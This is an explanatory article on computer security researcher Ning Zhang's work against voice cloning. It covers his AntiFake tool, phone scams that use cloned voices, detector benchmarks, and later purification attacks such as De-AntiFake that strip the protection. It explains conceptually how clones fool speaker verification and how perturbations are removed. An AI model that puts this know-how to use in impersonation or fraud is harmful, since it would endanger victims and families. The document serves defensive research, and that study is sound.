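# Ning Zhang on voice cloning, deepfakes and the misuse of generative AI

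## Who Ning Zhang is and how he describes the threat

Ning Zhang is a computer security researcher at Washington University in St. Louis (WashU). Part of his work concerns voice cloning, which uses a recording of a person to generate speech that sounds like them. Cloning has honest uses, such as helping people who have lost their voices speak again. It also makes it possible to create voice deepfakes, which are cloned speech that people or machines wrongly accept as real. In November 2023 Zhang's group published AntiFake, a research tool that alters a recording slightly so that AI models cannot clone the voice in it well.

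Voice research is a secondary part of Ning Zhang's career. His main field is system security, which WashU McKelvey Engineering's *Ning Zhang* places at the intersection of security, computer architecture and programming languages. According to his curriculum vitae, he worked for the defence contractor Raytheon from 2007 to 2018, completed a doctorate part-time at Virginia Tech during those years, and joined WashU in 2018. Many of his papers deal with computers that control physical machinery. A few deal with attacks on speech systems, including SurfingAttack (2020), which used ultrasonic waves to send hidden commands to voice assistants, and he began this work before he turned to defending audio. Greenbaum (2026), in *The unseen war*, a profile for the engineering school's magazine, gives his current post as Spencer T. Olin Career Development Associate Professor and traces his outlook to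 his defence work, where a system failure could kill people. Zhang has also said that he was bad at video games as a child and modified the computer so that he won. Later, he said, he felt he should "use my skill to do good things for humanity".

His public statements on cloned voices fall within about eight months:

- 13 November 2023: an NPR story, which also ran as MPR News' *Worried about AI hijacking your voice for a deepfake?*
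- 27 November 2023: a talk on AntiFake at a security conference in Copenhagen. The university's account is by Ballard, in *Defending your voice against deepfakes*, and Scientific American's *How To Keep AI From Stealing the Sound of Your Voice* repeats some of the same remarks.
- January 2024: a written entry, FTC's *DeFake*, for a contest that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, held on voice cloning. Popular Science's *The FTC wants your help fighting AI vocal cloning scams* (2024) gives 2 to 12 January as the window for entries.
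- April 2024: the FTC named Zhang among the winners. Further remarks appeared in a university release by Ballard, in *DeFake tool protects voice recordings from cybercriminals*, and, around the same time, in a radio interview, KMOX's *Wash U assistant professor proposes using audio "water mark" to protect voices*.
- Undated, but online by May 2024: a television report on a local phone scam by KSDK.
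- 2024, after the contest: Science News Explores' *A new tool could guard against deepfake voice scams* (2024)
- June 2024: St. Louis Public Radio's *Researchers race to keep up with improving AI voice clones* (2024)

Zhang has gone on talking about AI since then, most recently in 2026, but the June 2024 interview is his last known statement on voice cloning. (Greenbaum has the order of the early events backwards: the profile credits the FTC contest with leading to AntiFake, which Zhang had presented before the contest took entries.)

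### How cloning works

Zhang told KMOX that a hacker needs an audio clip that "identifies you as a person or a speaker", because the AI works from "the signature of the sound". The technical term for this signature is a speaker embedding. It is a list of numbers that represents whose voice is in a recording, and it is used by the synthesizer, the AI model that produces the cloned speech. Zhiyuan Yu, Zhang's doctoral student and the AntiFake paper's first author, told Science News Explores that it is like an address on a map of all voices, where similar voices sit close together.

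The process has three steps:

1. Someone gives the synthesizer a short recording of the target.
2. The synthesizer reduces that recording to an embedding. What the target happened to be saying matters little here, since the embedding is meant to capture the voice and not the words.
3. The user supplies a new sentence, and the synthesizer generates speech that says it, with the embedding setting the voice.

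The same kind of numbers lets software check identities. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, a study of how people and models judge whose voice they are hearing, explain the usual comparison. Given embeddings $\mathbf{e}_1$ and $\mathbf{e}_2$ from two recordings, the software computes the cosine similarity

$$c = \frac{\mathbf{e}_1 \cdot \mathbf{e}_2}{\|\mathbf{e}_1\| \, \|\mathbf{e}_2\|}$$

which reaches 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Speaker verification, the software some banks use to decide whether a caller is the customer, can accept the caller when $c$ is high enough. A good clone imitates exactly what this test measures. Tang and Groh expect that a typical bank system would accept many clones, including some that a human listener would take for a different person. Fooling a bank's software and fooling a customer's mother are therefore separate problems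 for a criminal, and the first may be easier.

### The threat as Zhang tells it

Zhang describes the danger most fully in the FTC entry, which lists the harms as "identity theft, fraud, and spreading misinformation". The entry is based on the observation that a cloner needs existing speech and generally collects it from public places such as social media. Zhang repeated this point in the April 2024 university release. He had said earlier, in Copenhagen, that criminals take the voice data people "put out there" and use it to impersonate them.

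By June 2024 Zhang had added phone calls as a second source of voice samples. If you answer an unknown number with "Hello, who's there?", he told St. Louis Public Radio, "this is enough to copy your voice". This extends the threat to people who have never posted a video, because the criminal can record them during the call. The risk also led Zhang to propose building protection into the phone.

Several claims that appear next to his name in the press are not his. Reporters at NPR, Scientific American and St. Louis Public Radio each wrote that a few seconds of speech are enough for a clone, and Science News Explores put it at about 30 seconds. Zhang himself told KSDK that it takes "about 0-3 seconds of someone's voice". (The zero is presumably not literal, since he told KMOX that a clip is needed.) In Science News Explores, it is Yu who says that attackers use these tools for financial fraud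 and to trick families. The St. Louis Public Radio reporter, not Zhang, wrote that scammers typically target people over 60 and cited an FTC figure of nearly $2.7 billion in losses for 2023. That sum covers all impersonation scams, with or without AI, so it is a very poor measure of the cloning problem.

### One call in St. Louis County

The KSDK report describes the kind of crime Zhang has in mind. On the night of 19 February a mother answered her phone and heard what sounded like her eldest daughter, crying because she had hit a man's car. Then a man came on the line and threatened to kidnap the daughter unless the mother wired $2,000 to Mexico from the Walmart in Manchester, Missouri. The mother kept him talking while she texted her other daughter to call 911 and track her phone. Towards the end of the call the first voice returned and told her to do what the men said. Two police cars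 reached the Walmart before she could send the money. An officer took the phone and said the call was a scam, and the man swore and hung up. Her first thought was that he really did have her daughter.

KSDK presents the voice as a clone, and the mother never doubted it, but the report contains no forensic evidence and does not establish where the callers got a sample. A stranger sobbing on the phone might have had some of the same effect.

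A Californian case in Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) follows nearly the same script. A man told Deborah Del Mastro that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, played a short recording of the daughter's panicked voice, and collected $5,400 by wire. Del Mastro learned that the kidnapping was fake only when her daughter failed to appear at the agreed pick-up spot and then answered her phone at work. In both calls the familiar voice said very little and the man did most of the talking. A clone used this way does not need to hold a conversation, and the listener is too distressed to judge it carefully.

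### How the account holds up

Later writers agree with Zhang on how much audio a clone needs. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who studies deepfakes, says that a few seconds are now enough for a convincing clone with natural rhythm, emotion and breathing. Lyu (2025) describes voice cloning as past the "indistinguishable threshold" in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*. Nautilus adds that a scammer can easily get that much audio from a short spam call, which is similar to Zhang's point about the greeting.

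These statements come from informed people, but they are not measurements. Tang and Groh come closer to a measurement. They used a commercial system to clone the voices of 100 public figures from a collection of recordings that averaged 11.6 seconds, with good results (discussed below). This is solid support for cloning from roughly ten seconds of speech. "Hello, who's there?" takes only a second or two, and the claim that such a greeting is enough still rests on expert opinion. The difference may not matter much in practice, since a caller who wants ten seconds of speech can ask a question.

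Tang and Groh had 1,290 listeners hear pairs of recordings and judge whether both came from the same person. When the pair was a real recording and a clone of the same speaker, 59% of responses were "same", compared with 69% for two real recordings of one speaker made on different occasions and 26% for real recordings of two different speakers. The rate for clones was therefore about three quarters of the way from the rate for different speakers to the rate for the same speaker. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) summarises a study by Barrington and colleagues (2025) that found a higher rate. Its participants matched clones to the real speaker about 80% of the time, and were right only about 60% of the time when asked whether a voice was AI-generated.

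Neither result applies directly to a parent on the phone. In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener did not identify the speaker, and people are considerably better at recognising voices they know. That familiarity should help a mother, but panic and a bad line should make the task harder, and no one in these studies was frightened.

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, tested voices in a setting closer to a real scam. They wrote short openings for fraudulent calls about banks, taxes, lotteries and prizes, had both human speakers and AI voices read them, and asked 22 people which was which. Accuracy was 37.5%, worse than chance. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The exact figure is unreliable because the study had so few listeners and only two voices of each kind, and the AI voices were stock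 voices, not clones of anyone the listeners knew. But the listeners relied on pauses, filler words and emotion to spot a human, and the AI clips had all of those too. This makes "listen carefully" poor advice and fits Zhang's premise that people need protection other than their own hearing.

Zhang's account looks weakest on the money lost to the family-emergency version of the scam. The FBI began to track AI separately in its figures for 2025. According to PPC Land, victims filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, out of $20.9 billion for all internet crime. Investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI total. Distress scams, in which a cloned voice plays a relative in trouble, came to just over $5 million, or about half of one per cent of the AI total. Older adults lost $352 million to AI-related fraud, according to AARP, the organisation for older Americans.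 The St. Louis Public Radio reporter was therefore right to worry about people over 60, but most of that money probably went to other kinds of fraud.

The FBI counted a case only if the complainant mentioned AI. The bureau thinks the totals could be too low, iTnews reports in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The undercount is probably worse for investment fraud than for distress calls, because once a parent finds the child safe at work, AI is now the obvious explanation for the voice. Even if the true figure for distress scams were ten times higher, it would still be a small share of the total.

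Cloned voices also appear in other categories. Investment schemes use fake endorsements in the voices of celebrities and executives, and criminals who impersonate a company's chief executive by email sometimes follow up with a phone call in a cloned voice. The FBI's figures do not show how much cloned voices contributed to those losses. Lyu reports that some large retailers receive more than 1,000 AI-generated scam calls a day. WBUR's *May I ask who's calling?* (2025) reports that the FBI warned in May 2025 of a campaign of text and voice messages that used AI to impersonate senior US officials. The evidence is therefore stronger for Zhang's broad list of harms than for the kidnapping call often used to illustrate it.

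### His view of AI in general

Zhang warns about these threats but does not oppose the technology. He told NPR in 2023 that generative AI "will change the world", and that someone has to "build up a layer of defense" because people misuse it. The FTC entry calls for regulation as well as technical protection, so that people use voice cloning for good ends. In June 2024, asked about public apprehension, he said "I share that fear", then immediately discussed how people might "ride the wave of AI" to get more done and live better. He imagined AI as "a partner who can work 24/7 and will not complain to me".

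His later remarks apply the same attitude to other problems. In 2025 his lab and its collaborators released PIGuard, a filter against prompt injection, in which an attacker uses deceptive text to take control of a language model's output. In *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*, Miller quotes Zhang as hoping that publishing the model, code and training data would help others in "advancing AGI safety" (artificial general intelligence). In April 2026 WashU (2026) asked him about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software flaws. He was not alarmed, and argued that a model that finds flaws at scale can also patch them at scale, and that defenders have the advantage of direct access to their own systems. He called such tools an "amplification of your personal capabilities", but added that AI has to become "more trustworthy and reliable"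 as people entrust more of their lives to it.

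## Why he prefers to protect recordings before they are cloned

A criminal needs a recording of a voice to clone it, so Zhang prefers to spoil the recording in advance. Most research on voice deepfakes has instead gone into detection, which judges whether existing audio is real or synthetic and so can catch a fake only after someone has made it. With AntiFake, the speaker alters a recording before posting it, so that a criminal who downloads the altered version gets a clone that sounds like somebody else.

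Some press accounts were more critical of detection than Zhang's group was. Scientific American wrote that conventional detection takes effect only after the damage is done. In *AntiFake*, the paper that introduced the tool, Yu, Zhai and Zhang (2023) credit detectors with "remarkable success" and call their own method "complementary" to them.

The milder claim is easier to defend, but Siwei Lyu gave a good reason for the stronger one in the NPR story that MPR News carried: detection works only on content that is already out, and a fake can cause harm even if it is flagged within a couple of minutes. That is a problem with a fake endorsement on social media, but less of one on the phone, where a bank can run a detector while the caller is still speaking and before any money moves.

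The two defences also depend on different people acting. In the St. Louis County call, a detector on the mother's phone might have warned her. AntiFake could have helped only if the callers used a clone and her daughter had treated her own recordings beforehand.

Before Zhang's group worked on prevention, Wenger and colleagues (2021) had pointed to it as a new direction alongside detection in *Hello, It's Me*, a study of attacks with synthetic speech. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to disrupt voice conversion but criticise it because each perturbation worked only against the model it was made for.

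### How detection has fared

The case for prevention would be much stronger if detection were about to fail. Visar Berisha, a professor at Arizona State University and a fellow winner of the FTC contest, predicted this in April 2024. He told NPR, in *The government announced winners of a contest to tell real voices*, that AI-based detectors would get worse every few months and "at some point, they will stop working altogether". Detectors of AI-written text had already deteriorated like this, and OpenAI had withdrawn its own within months. Voice detectors also need constant retraining to catch the output of new synthesizers. Berisha had some stake in the prediction, because he was promoting an alternative system that uses a device's sensors to confirm that a human body is producing the speech.

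So far he looks wrong about the best commercial detectors and roughly right about the free ones. Podonos runs a leaderboard that scores detectors on 4,524 short clips, half real and half made by about 25 current synthesizers, and keeps the correct answers private. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, report that 13 of 28 systems reached 95% accuracy in the 29 October 2026 release, up from two of eight in May. The top two systems each made three mistakes, an accuracy of 99.93%.

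There are reasons to discount these results somewhat. The three authors work for Neural Defend, which makes both of the top systems. Vendors now run their own detectors on the clips, send in the answers, and see the score before they decide whether to publish it. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* acknowledges that the test covers only English. More importantly for scam calls, the results are for studio audio. Podonos has prepared versions of the clips that imitate phone lines, but had published no results for them by the October release.

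Small error rates also matter a lot when nearly all callers are honest. If one call in a thousand to a bank uses a clone, the leading detectors, which wrongly flag about 0.1% of real speech, would raise about one false alarm for every clone caught. Pindrop, a security company whose work the FTC also recognised in 2024, scored 95% on the leaderboard but flagged 6.2% of real speech, which would mean more than 60 false alarms per clone. AntiFake avoids this problem because it doesn't classify speech as real or fake.

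The free detectors do far worse. Nine of the 11 systems with downloadable weights on the Podonos leaderboard scored between 48% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Sharma and Wang (2026), in *VoxENES 2026*, found much the same when they ran eight existing detectors, without retraining, on speech from synthesizers released or updated between 2023 and 2025. They reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags real speech. Guessing would give a rate of 50%. The best detector had a rate of 29%, and four of the eight had rates of 47% or more. Ordinary MP3 compression raised the best detector's rate from 27% on untouched clips to 48%.

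Detectors had already struggled with real-world fakes. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) recounts how leading audio detectors scored about half as high as usual on deepfakes that people had circulated in 2024. In July 2026 Hany Farid, a professor who builds detection tools, told Here & Now in *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) that deepfakes had become good enough to evade some of his own tools.

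Human listeners are not a good substitute. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, had 1,768 people play an online game in which they judged single clips. The players caught 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but accepted only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. An in-house detector got 94.5% right overall, though only about 84% of the fakes from one widely used family of synthesizers. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells both synthetic voices and detectors.)

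A bank that pays for a frequently updated detector therefore probably gets decent protection, though it is less clear how well the detector works on phone audio, while someone who downloads a free detector is not well protected. Prevention can still help as the extra layer that the AntiFake paper describes, but not as a replacement for detection.

### The "cybercriminals' toolbox" and Glaze

In the university's account by Ballard, Zhang said that AntiFake uses a technique from the "cybercriminals' toolbox". The technique is the adversarial example, an input with small, carefully computed changes that cause an AI model to make a mistake. An attacker might use one to make an image classifier mislabel a picture, or to hide a command to a voice assistant inside a song. The examples in the AntiFake paper come from academic research, not from criminals, so "toolbox" is best read as a loose name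 for methods of attack. AntiFake reverses the roles, since the criminal runs the AI model and the victim supplies the misleading input.

Others had already protected images this way. Zhang told NPR that the inspiration was Glaze, a University of Chicago tool that lets artists alter their pictures slightly before publishing them, to stop image generators from copying their style. Yu and colleagues also cite Fawkes, which similarly alters photographs to defeat face recognition. Applying the idea to speech meant handling voice models that the defender has never seen and accounting for the fact that people notice some kinds of noise much more than others.

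### How AntiFake works

AntiFake searches for a protective perturbation, which is noise that it adds to a recording. People should still hear the speaker in the protected recording, but a clone made from it should sound like someone else.

The target is the speaker embedding, since the synthesizer takes the voice from there. Let $g(x)$ be the embedding that an encoder, the part of a synthesizer that reads the voice, computes from $x$. In slightly simplified notation, the goal that Yu and colleagues set is

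$$\max_{d} \; D\big(g(x+d),\, g(x)\big) - \alpha\, M(d)$$

where $D$ is the distance between two embeddings, $M(d)$ is how noticeable the noise is to a person, and $\alpha$ sets how much protection to give up for better sound. The first term pushes the embedding away from the real speaker. The second keeps the noise small. The result should also satisfy three conditions:

- Listeners recognise the same speaker in $x$ and $x + d$.
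- Listeners hear different speakers in the clone from $x$ and the clone from $x + d$.
- Speaker verification software also treats those two clones as different speakers.

If the embedding moves too far from the original, the synthesizer may produce silence or whistling, and the criminal will realise that something is wrong with the sample. AntiFake therefore has two ways of limiting the distance. One sets a threshold and gives little reward for going beyond it. The other picks a recording $x_T$ of a different person and minimises $D(g(x+d), g(x_T))$, which moves the embedding towards a real voice. Only 13.6% of the clones sounded like that person, but this doesn't matter as long as they stop sounding like the victim.

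Synthesizers often cut a recording into segments, compute an embedding for each and combine them, so a few segments whose embeddings barely change can undo the protection gained from the rest. AntiFake therefore gives extra weight to the segments whose embeddings have changed least. To make the noise less obvious, it concentrates it in frequencies that people hear less well and takes into account how loud the speech is, since loud speech masks more noise. The optimisation seems to be necessary, since random noise with the same distribution protected recordings less well, according to the group's code page, WUSTL-CSPL's *AntiFake*.

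The defender does not know which synthesizer the criminal will use, so cannot compute $g$ for it. Yu and colleagues assume that good encoders resemble one another, because all of them have to map one person's recordings to nearby points and different people's to distant ones. They optimise the noise against four encoders with different designs and training data, hoping that noise that works against all four will also work against a fifth.

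They then tested the protection with fewer encoders. The table shows some results for TorToiSe, an open-source synthesizer, and ElevenLabs, a commercial one. The percentages are the share of clones that speaker verification stopped accepting after protection. The encoders are AdaIN, GE2E, H/ASP and ViT.

| Encoders used | TorToiSe | ElevenLabs | Sound quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT only | 100% | 8.6% | 3.74 |
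| GE2E only | 20.6% | 16.8% | 3.77 |
| All except ViT | 24.6% | 90.6% | 3.46 |
| All except AdaIN | 98.6% | 92.0% | 3.50 |
| All four | 99.2% | 97.7% | 3.37 |

The ElevenLabs results support the theory, since no single encoder gave much protection but combinations did. The TorToiSe results are less encouraging. Every combination that included ViT, which TorToiSe evidently shares, stopped at least 79.8% of the clones, while no combination without it stopped more than 36.8%. Resemblance between encoders seems to carry over to some unknown models but not others. This matters in practice because the group set the public code to use only three encoders to save computing power.

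No formula captures exactly when two voices sound different to a person, so AntiFake relies partly on the user's judgment. It plays five voices from public speech collections, and the user rates how different each one sounds from their own. AntiFake combines these ratings with the distances between embeddings to choose the target voice. After the optimisation, the user hears a trial clone made from the protected recording, and can continue or start again if it still sounds too familiar. The optimisation took about 197 seconds on average on a powerful graphics card, for clips a few seconds long.

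### The 2023 test

Yu and colleagues took five clips from each of 100 speakers in four public speech collections, and wrote or collected 24 sentences that a criminal might want to fake. Running every combination through five synthesizers produced 60,000 clones. From these they picked 600 that sounded like the victim to human listeners and got past at least one of three speaker verification systems. Two of the systems used methods from 2000 and 2010, and the third was a commercial product from Microsoft.

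They then protected the original recordings behind the 600 clones and cloned them again. Speaker verification now rejected between 98.5% and 100% of the new clones, depending on the system and on which way of limiting the push they used. The well-known figure of "over 95%" is thus slightly cautious. Starting from clones that had succeeded was sensible, because a clone that would have failed anyway reveals nothing about the protection. (The 600 were a sample, so they do not mean that only 1% of the clones were convincing.)

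Science News Explores reported that more than 95% of the new clones no longer tricked "people or voice-authentication systems", but that percentage counts only rejections by the software. Listeners separately rated how different the new clones sounded from the victim, and the average was close to 4.9 out of 5. That result is at least as impressive, and more relevant to a parent listening on the phone.

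The claim that AntiFake works against unknown models is weaker. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the encoders in the four open-source synthesizers overlap with AntiFake's own four. They argue that this does not undermine the test, but the TorToiSe result suggests that the overlap helped AntiFake. ElevenLabs was the only true black-box model of the five, so the evidence in 2023 for protection against unseen synthesizers came from a single product.

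### Ease of use and sound quality

A separate study with 24 people measured whether they could use AntiFake and whether protected speech remained clear, but not how well the tool protected it. The participants followed the tool's instructions, transcribed protected clips before hearing the originals, and filled in a standard usability questionnaire. The average usability score was 87.6 out of 100, where 68 is typical. Everyone's transcriptions matched what the speaker had said, and the average rating for sound quality was 3.54 out of 5. Four people wanted a one-click version.

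The university's release cited this study as confirmation that the tool was accessible to diverse populations, but a study of 24 people, only four of them over 50, is weak evidence for that. The group's released code is also harder to use than the score suggests. Users have to set up a Python environment, convert their audio and type commands, which Scientific American noted takes programming skills.

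Protected recordings are intelligible, but Science News Explores reported that people can hear background noise in them. The phrase "imperceptible to the human ear" comes from the April 2024 WashU release on DeFake, which cites no listening test to support it. Zhang himself said, in that release and in 2023, that the audio "still sounds right to human listeners", which can still be true if some noise is audible.

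The paper's figures are consistent with this. Depending on the method, protected clips scored 3.44 or 3.32 out of 5 on an automated quality rating, which Yu and colleagues compare with 3.45 for unprotected speech from one of their four sources. The comparison probably understates how much AntiFake lowers sound quality. Clips protected against a single encoder scored between 3.74 and 3.84, so the unprotected recordings presumably averaged more than 3.45.

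Yu told Science News Explores that people can hear the noise because his team doesn't know which model a scammer will use. If the team knew, he said, it could design noise that people cannot hear. EURECOM's *Safeguarding Voices via Adversarial Examples*, the abstract of a talk on AntiFake, describes a trade-off between sound quality, strength of protection and ease of use.

Shimaa Ahmed, a computer security researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who did not work on AntiFake, saw value in the tool but worried about people who earn a living with their voices. She told Science News Explores that they would want their voices left unaltered. Voice actors and singers have a lot to lose from cloning, but they are also the people least able to accept a noisy recording. Yu agreed that this was a problem and suggested that a future version could change the rhythm or tone of the voice instead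 of adding noise, so that the result would sound clear. Other researchers have kept working on quieter noise. *SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose first author is Zhisheng Zhang of Beijing, not Ning Zhang, describes its own tool's perturbations as imperceptible.

### Voices that are already public

AntiFake cannot protect recordings that are already public. Zhang told NPR that it would not protect people whose voices are widely available online, and added, "All defenses have limitations, right?" One clean recording may be enough for a clone, so protecting new ones achieves little while old ones remain easy to find. Yu and colleagues recommend that users also untag themselves from public recordings and use privacy laws to have voice samples removed. The tool also does not stop a scammer from secretly recording someone who is speaking.

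Private individuals with few recordings online therefore gain the most. The obvious danger for them is a call to their family or their bank in a cloned voice. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told Scientific American that AntiFake could "raise the bar" so that only determined and well-funded attackers succeed, and it may do that for these people. Celebrities and chief executives, whose voices turn up in fake investment endorsements, gain very little.

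## Whether the protection lasts

A recording that someone posts today may stay online for years, so AntiFake is much less useful if its protection fails as soon as attackers get better tools. Zhang has made two claims that the protection will last, one much stronger than the other.

In November 2023 Zhang told Ballard that he did not know what would come next in AI voice technology, but thought that turning attackers' techniques against them "will continue to be effective", even if the engineering had to change. This claim about the strategy could be true even if every version of AntiFake stopped working after a year or two, as long as someone could build another.

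Zhang made a stronger claim two months later in the FTC contest entry for DeFake, which works on the same principle as AntiFake. He wrote that the weakness it exploits "simply cannot be patched", unlike a flaw in ordinary software, though further down the page he wrote that it "cannot be easily patched", which is a much weaker claim. He also argued against the threat of purification, in which an attacker processes a protected recording to remove the perturbation before cloning it. Filtering strong enough to do this, he argued, also damages the audio too badly for it to be useful for cloning.

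### The filtering dilemma in 2023

The evidence for the dilemma seems to come from tests that Yu and colleagues ran for the AntiFake paper. They put protected recordings through four simple kinds of signal processing, and most of the protection survived. Frequency filtering weakened the protection most but also altered the speech. Clones made from the filtered recordings sounded blurred, and all failed speaker verification.

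They also tried a slower attack, in which a search program repeatedly adjusted the recording using feedback from verification software. Three of 100 attempts produced a clone that passed verification, each after roughly 8,000 to 9,000 rounds. Yu and colleagues still warned that an attacker with unlimited queries could always find the perturbation, and that better purification might one day remove it without any knowledge of the original voice. Zhang was thus more confident in the contest entry than in his own paper.

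### De-AntiFake

Better purification appeared in 2025. In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested AntiFake and two other protection tools against attackers who purify recordings before cloning them. They took five sentences from each of 25 speakers, cloned them with six models, and kept the 739 of 750 clones that at least one of two speaker verification systems accepted. They then protected the recordings and cloned them again, with and without purification. The table shows the share of clones each system accepted when AntiFake protected the recordings, averaged over the six models.

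| Purification | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 16% |
| Best simple signal processing of the kind used in 2023 | 16% | 11% |
| Best earlier purification method | 40% | 45% |
| Fan and colleagues' own method | 66% | 76% |

The second row supports the 2023 finding, since simple processing gave the attacker essentially no help. AntiFake also resisted the best earlier method better than the other two tools did. With those tools, the systems accepted between 66% and 78% of the clones made using that method. But with the new method, the systems accepted most of the clones, whichever tool had protected the recording. The figures may understate the damage, because a clone had to pass only one system to enter the test, so neither system would necessarily have accepted all 739 without protection.

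Zhang's dilemma, which implies that these clones should sound bad, fairly describes the simple filters his group tested but not purification in general. It held to some extent for earlier purification methods, which left recordings muffled, with noticeable artefacts. But clones made with the new method scored 3.36 out of 5 on an automated quality rating, compared with 3.42 for clones of clean recordings and 3.16 for clones of unpurified protected recordings. Twenty listeners, who made 800 judgements in total, also found that purification brought the clones closer to the real speaker.

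### Newer cloning models

AntiFake also stops far fewer clones from some models that it was not built for. Two of the six models in De-AntiFake, OpenVoice and SeedVC, were black-box models. Without any purification, the verification systems accepted 33% to 46% of their clones, compared with 0% to 6% for the other four models. In 2023 the figure for ElevenLabs, also a black-box model, was 2.3%. The two tests used different speakers and verification software, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large.

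SeedVC is particularly hard to protect against because it takes information about the speaker from other features of the sound as well as from a speaker embedding. The other two protection tools failed against it even when Fan and colleagues gave them full access to the model. Yu and colleagues had warned that future synthesizers might not use speaker embeddings at all, and SeedVC relies on them only partly.

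In *Silence-the-Mimic*, Xu (2026) tested AntiFake on ElevenLabs again, using the public three-encoder code. Verification software rejected 81.8% of the clones, compared with 90.6% in 2023 using what appear to be the same three encoders. The protected recordings also sounded much worse, with an automated quality score of 2.30 out of 5, down from 3.46.

Xu then tried four open models that were not in the 2023 test, and let AntiFake use each model's own encoder, an advantage a real user would not have. With AntiFake's usual balance between protection and sound quality, verification rejected 91% to 100% of the clones, but the protected recordings scored only 1.1 to 2.0 for quality. When Xu raised quality to about 3 or higher, the rejection rate fell to between 41% and 80%. Xu chose these settings by hand and was promoting a rival tool, which are reasons for some caution about the exact numbers.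 The rival tool has a similar but milder problem. On ElevenLabs, it produced better sound (3.37) but stopped fewer clones (71.5%), and Xu tested it only against simple signal processing.

### A fixed recording and a changing attacker

Zhang's premise about AI models has held up better than AntiFake. In *RVCBench*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran recordings protected by several newer tools, though not AntiFake, through 18 modern open cloning models. The strongest perturbations disrupted most of the models, and an ordinary denoiser reversed little of that effect.

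This is good evidence that developers have not patched the weakness, but weaker evidence that they can't. Many of the models also did badly when the recording had background noise or other people talking. Developers have commercial reasons to fix that, since customers' recordings are often noisy, and the fix might make some perturbations less effective. Jin and colleagues recommend that developers account for both noise and perturbations when training future models.

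Even if Zhang is right that every future model will have the weakness, a protected recording may not stay protected. Someone who attacks an AI system with adversarial examples usually goes last, because the system is already running and the attacker can keep adjusting the input until it makes a mistake. With AntiFake, the criminal goes last. The user has to choose the perturbation before posting the file, and the criminal can then choose the cloning model, the purification method and the date. Voices change slowly, so the criminal loses little by waiting. Some perturbation may well fool a synthesizer released in 2028, but that doesn't help if the file posted in 2023 contains a different one.

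In the contest entry, Zhang replies that developers can build new attacks and new cloning models into later versions of DeFake. This helps with recordings that people have not posted yet. For recordings already online, someone would have to protect the original again and replace the public copy, which would not affect any copies that criminals had already downloaded.

A better reply is that the strongest purifiers are AI models too. If the weakness is universal, they should also have it, and a protector could look for a perturbation that survives them. Fan and colleagues tested this by giving the protector full knowledge of the purifier and trying two ways of designing perturbations around it. With the most thorough version of one approach, verification software still accepted more than 80% of the clones after purification with their method. The figure was 94% when the protector ignored purification,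 so planning for it helped only a little.

That result is not decisive, because the test used an older protection tool, AttackVC, instead of AntiFake, and Fan and colleagues had to use an approximation because the full calculations took too much computing. A better approximation might give stronger protection. But a real user would know much less about the attacker's purifier than the protector in this test did.

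Ben Zhao's case for AntiFake is more modest and survives most of these objections. He told Scientific American that no digital security system, including AntiFake, gives complete protection, but he expected that making attacks harder would reduce voice scams and the use of fake clips for bullying in schools. This is plausible for criminals who choose victims by convenience, because they can move on to somebody whose recordings are unprotected, but less plausible for those who want to impersonate a particular person. Attacks may also get easier with time, since the first person to build a good purifier needs expertise but later users only need a copy.

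Zhang's known statements on voice cloning all predate De-AntiFake, so none is a reply to it. The undated EURECOM abstract calls AntiFake an "initial step" and mentions an "ongoing need for robust and sustainable defenses". This wording is much closer to the caution of the 2023 paper than to "simply cannot be patched".

### Tools from 2025 and 2026

The best support for Zhang's milder claim, about the strategy, is that other researchers keep building tools on it. Many of these tools try to survive purification, to work on live speech, or both:

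- *RoVo* (2025) alters an internal representation of the speech and not the audio signal directly, so that speech enhancement software has more trouble undoing the change.
- *Enkidu* (2025) describes a reusable perturbation that software can attach to a user's speech in real time.
- *ClearMask* (2025) avoids added noise. It masks parts of the sound spectrum, shifts the style of the audio and adds artificial reverberation. A live version works with a delay of milliseconds.
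- *SceneGuard* (2025) gives up on inaudible perturbations, on the grounds that ordinary compression or denoising can weaken them, and uses audible background noise that suits the setting.
- *MUTE* (2026) protects against fake talking-head videos, with an optional setting against voice cloning. Like AntiFake, it does not help if the attacker has another, unprotected recording.

*SpeechShield*, a 2026 conference paper by Liu, Dong and colleagues, makes the most direct comparison with AntiFake. It describes a tool that can protect livestreams. The tool concentrates its perturbation in the harmonics and resonances that give a voice its character, so that the perturbation is hard to remove without damaging the voice. This is meant to restore the dilemma that De-AntiFake removed.

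The attacker in their test is more patient than the one AntiFake was designed for, and trains a model on many recordings of the victim. SpeechShield is designed to make the clone unintelligible as well as unlike the speaker, so Liu and colleagues measured how many words speech recognition software got wrong in the cloned speech, and how similar the clone's speaker embedding was to the victim's. More errors and lower similarity mean better protection. The table shows the results for one cloning model, before and after the purification method from De-AntiFake. SafeSpeech is the Beijing tool from 2025, and its ranges cover two settings.

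| Tool | Word errors before | Word errors after | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 49% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| SafeSpeech | 97–99% | 45% | 0.18–0.29 | 0.39 |
| SpeechShield | 95% | 71% | 0.11 | 0.27 |

Random noise, with no purification, produced 28% word errors and a similarity of 0.47. Once an attacker had purified the recordings, AntiFake had slightly less effect than this noise. SpeechShield kept much more of its effect, though its own developers ran that test.

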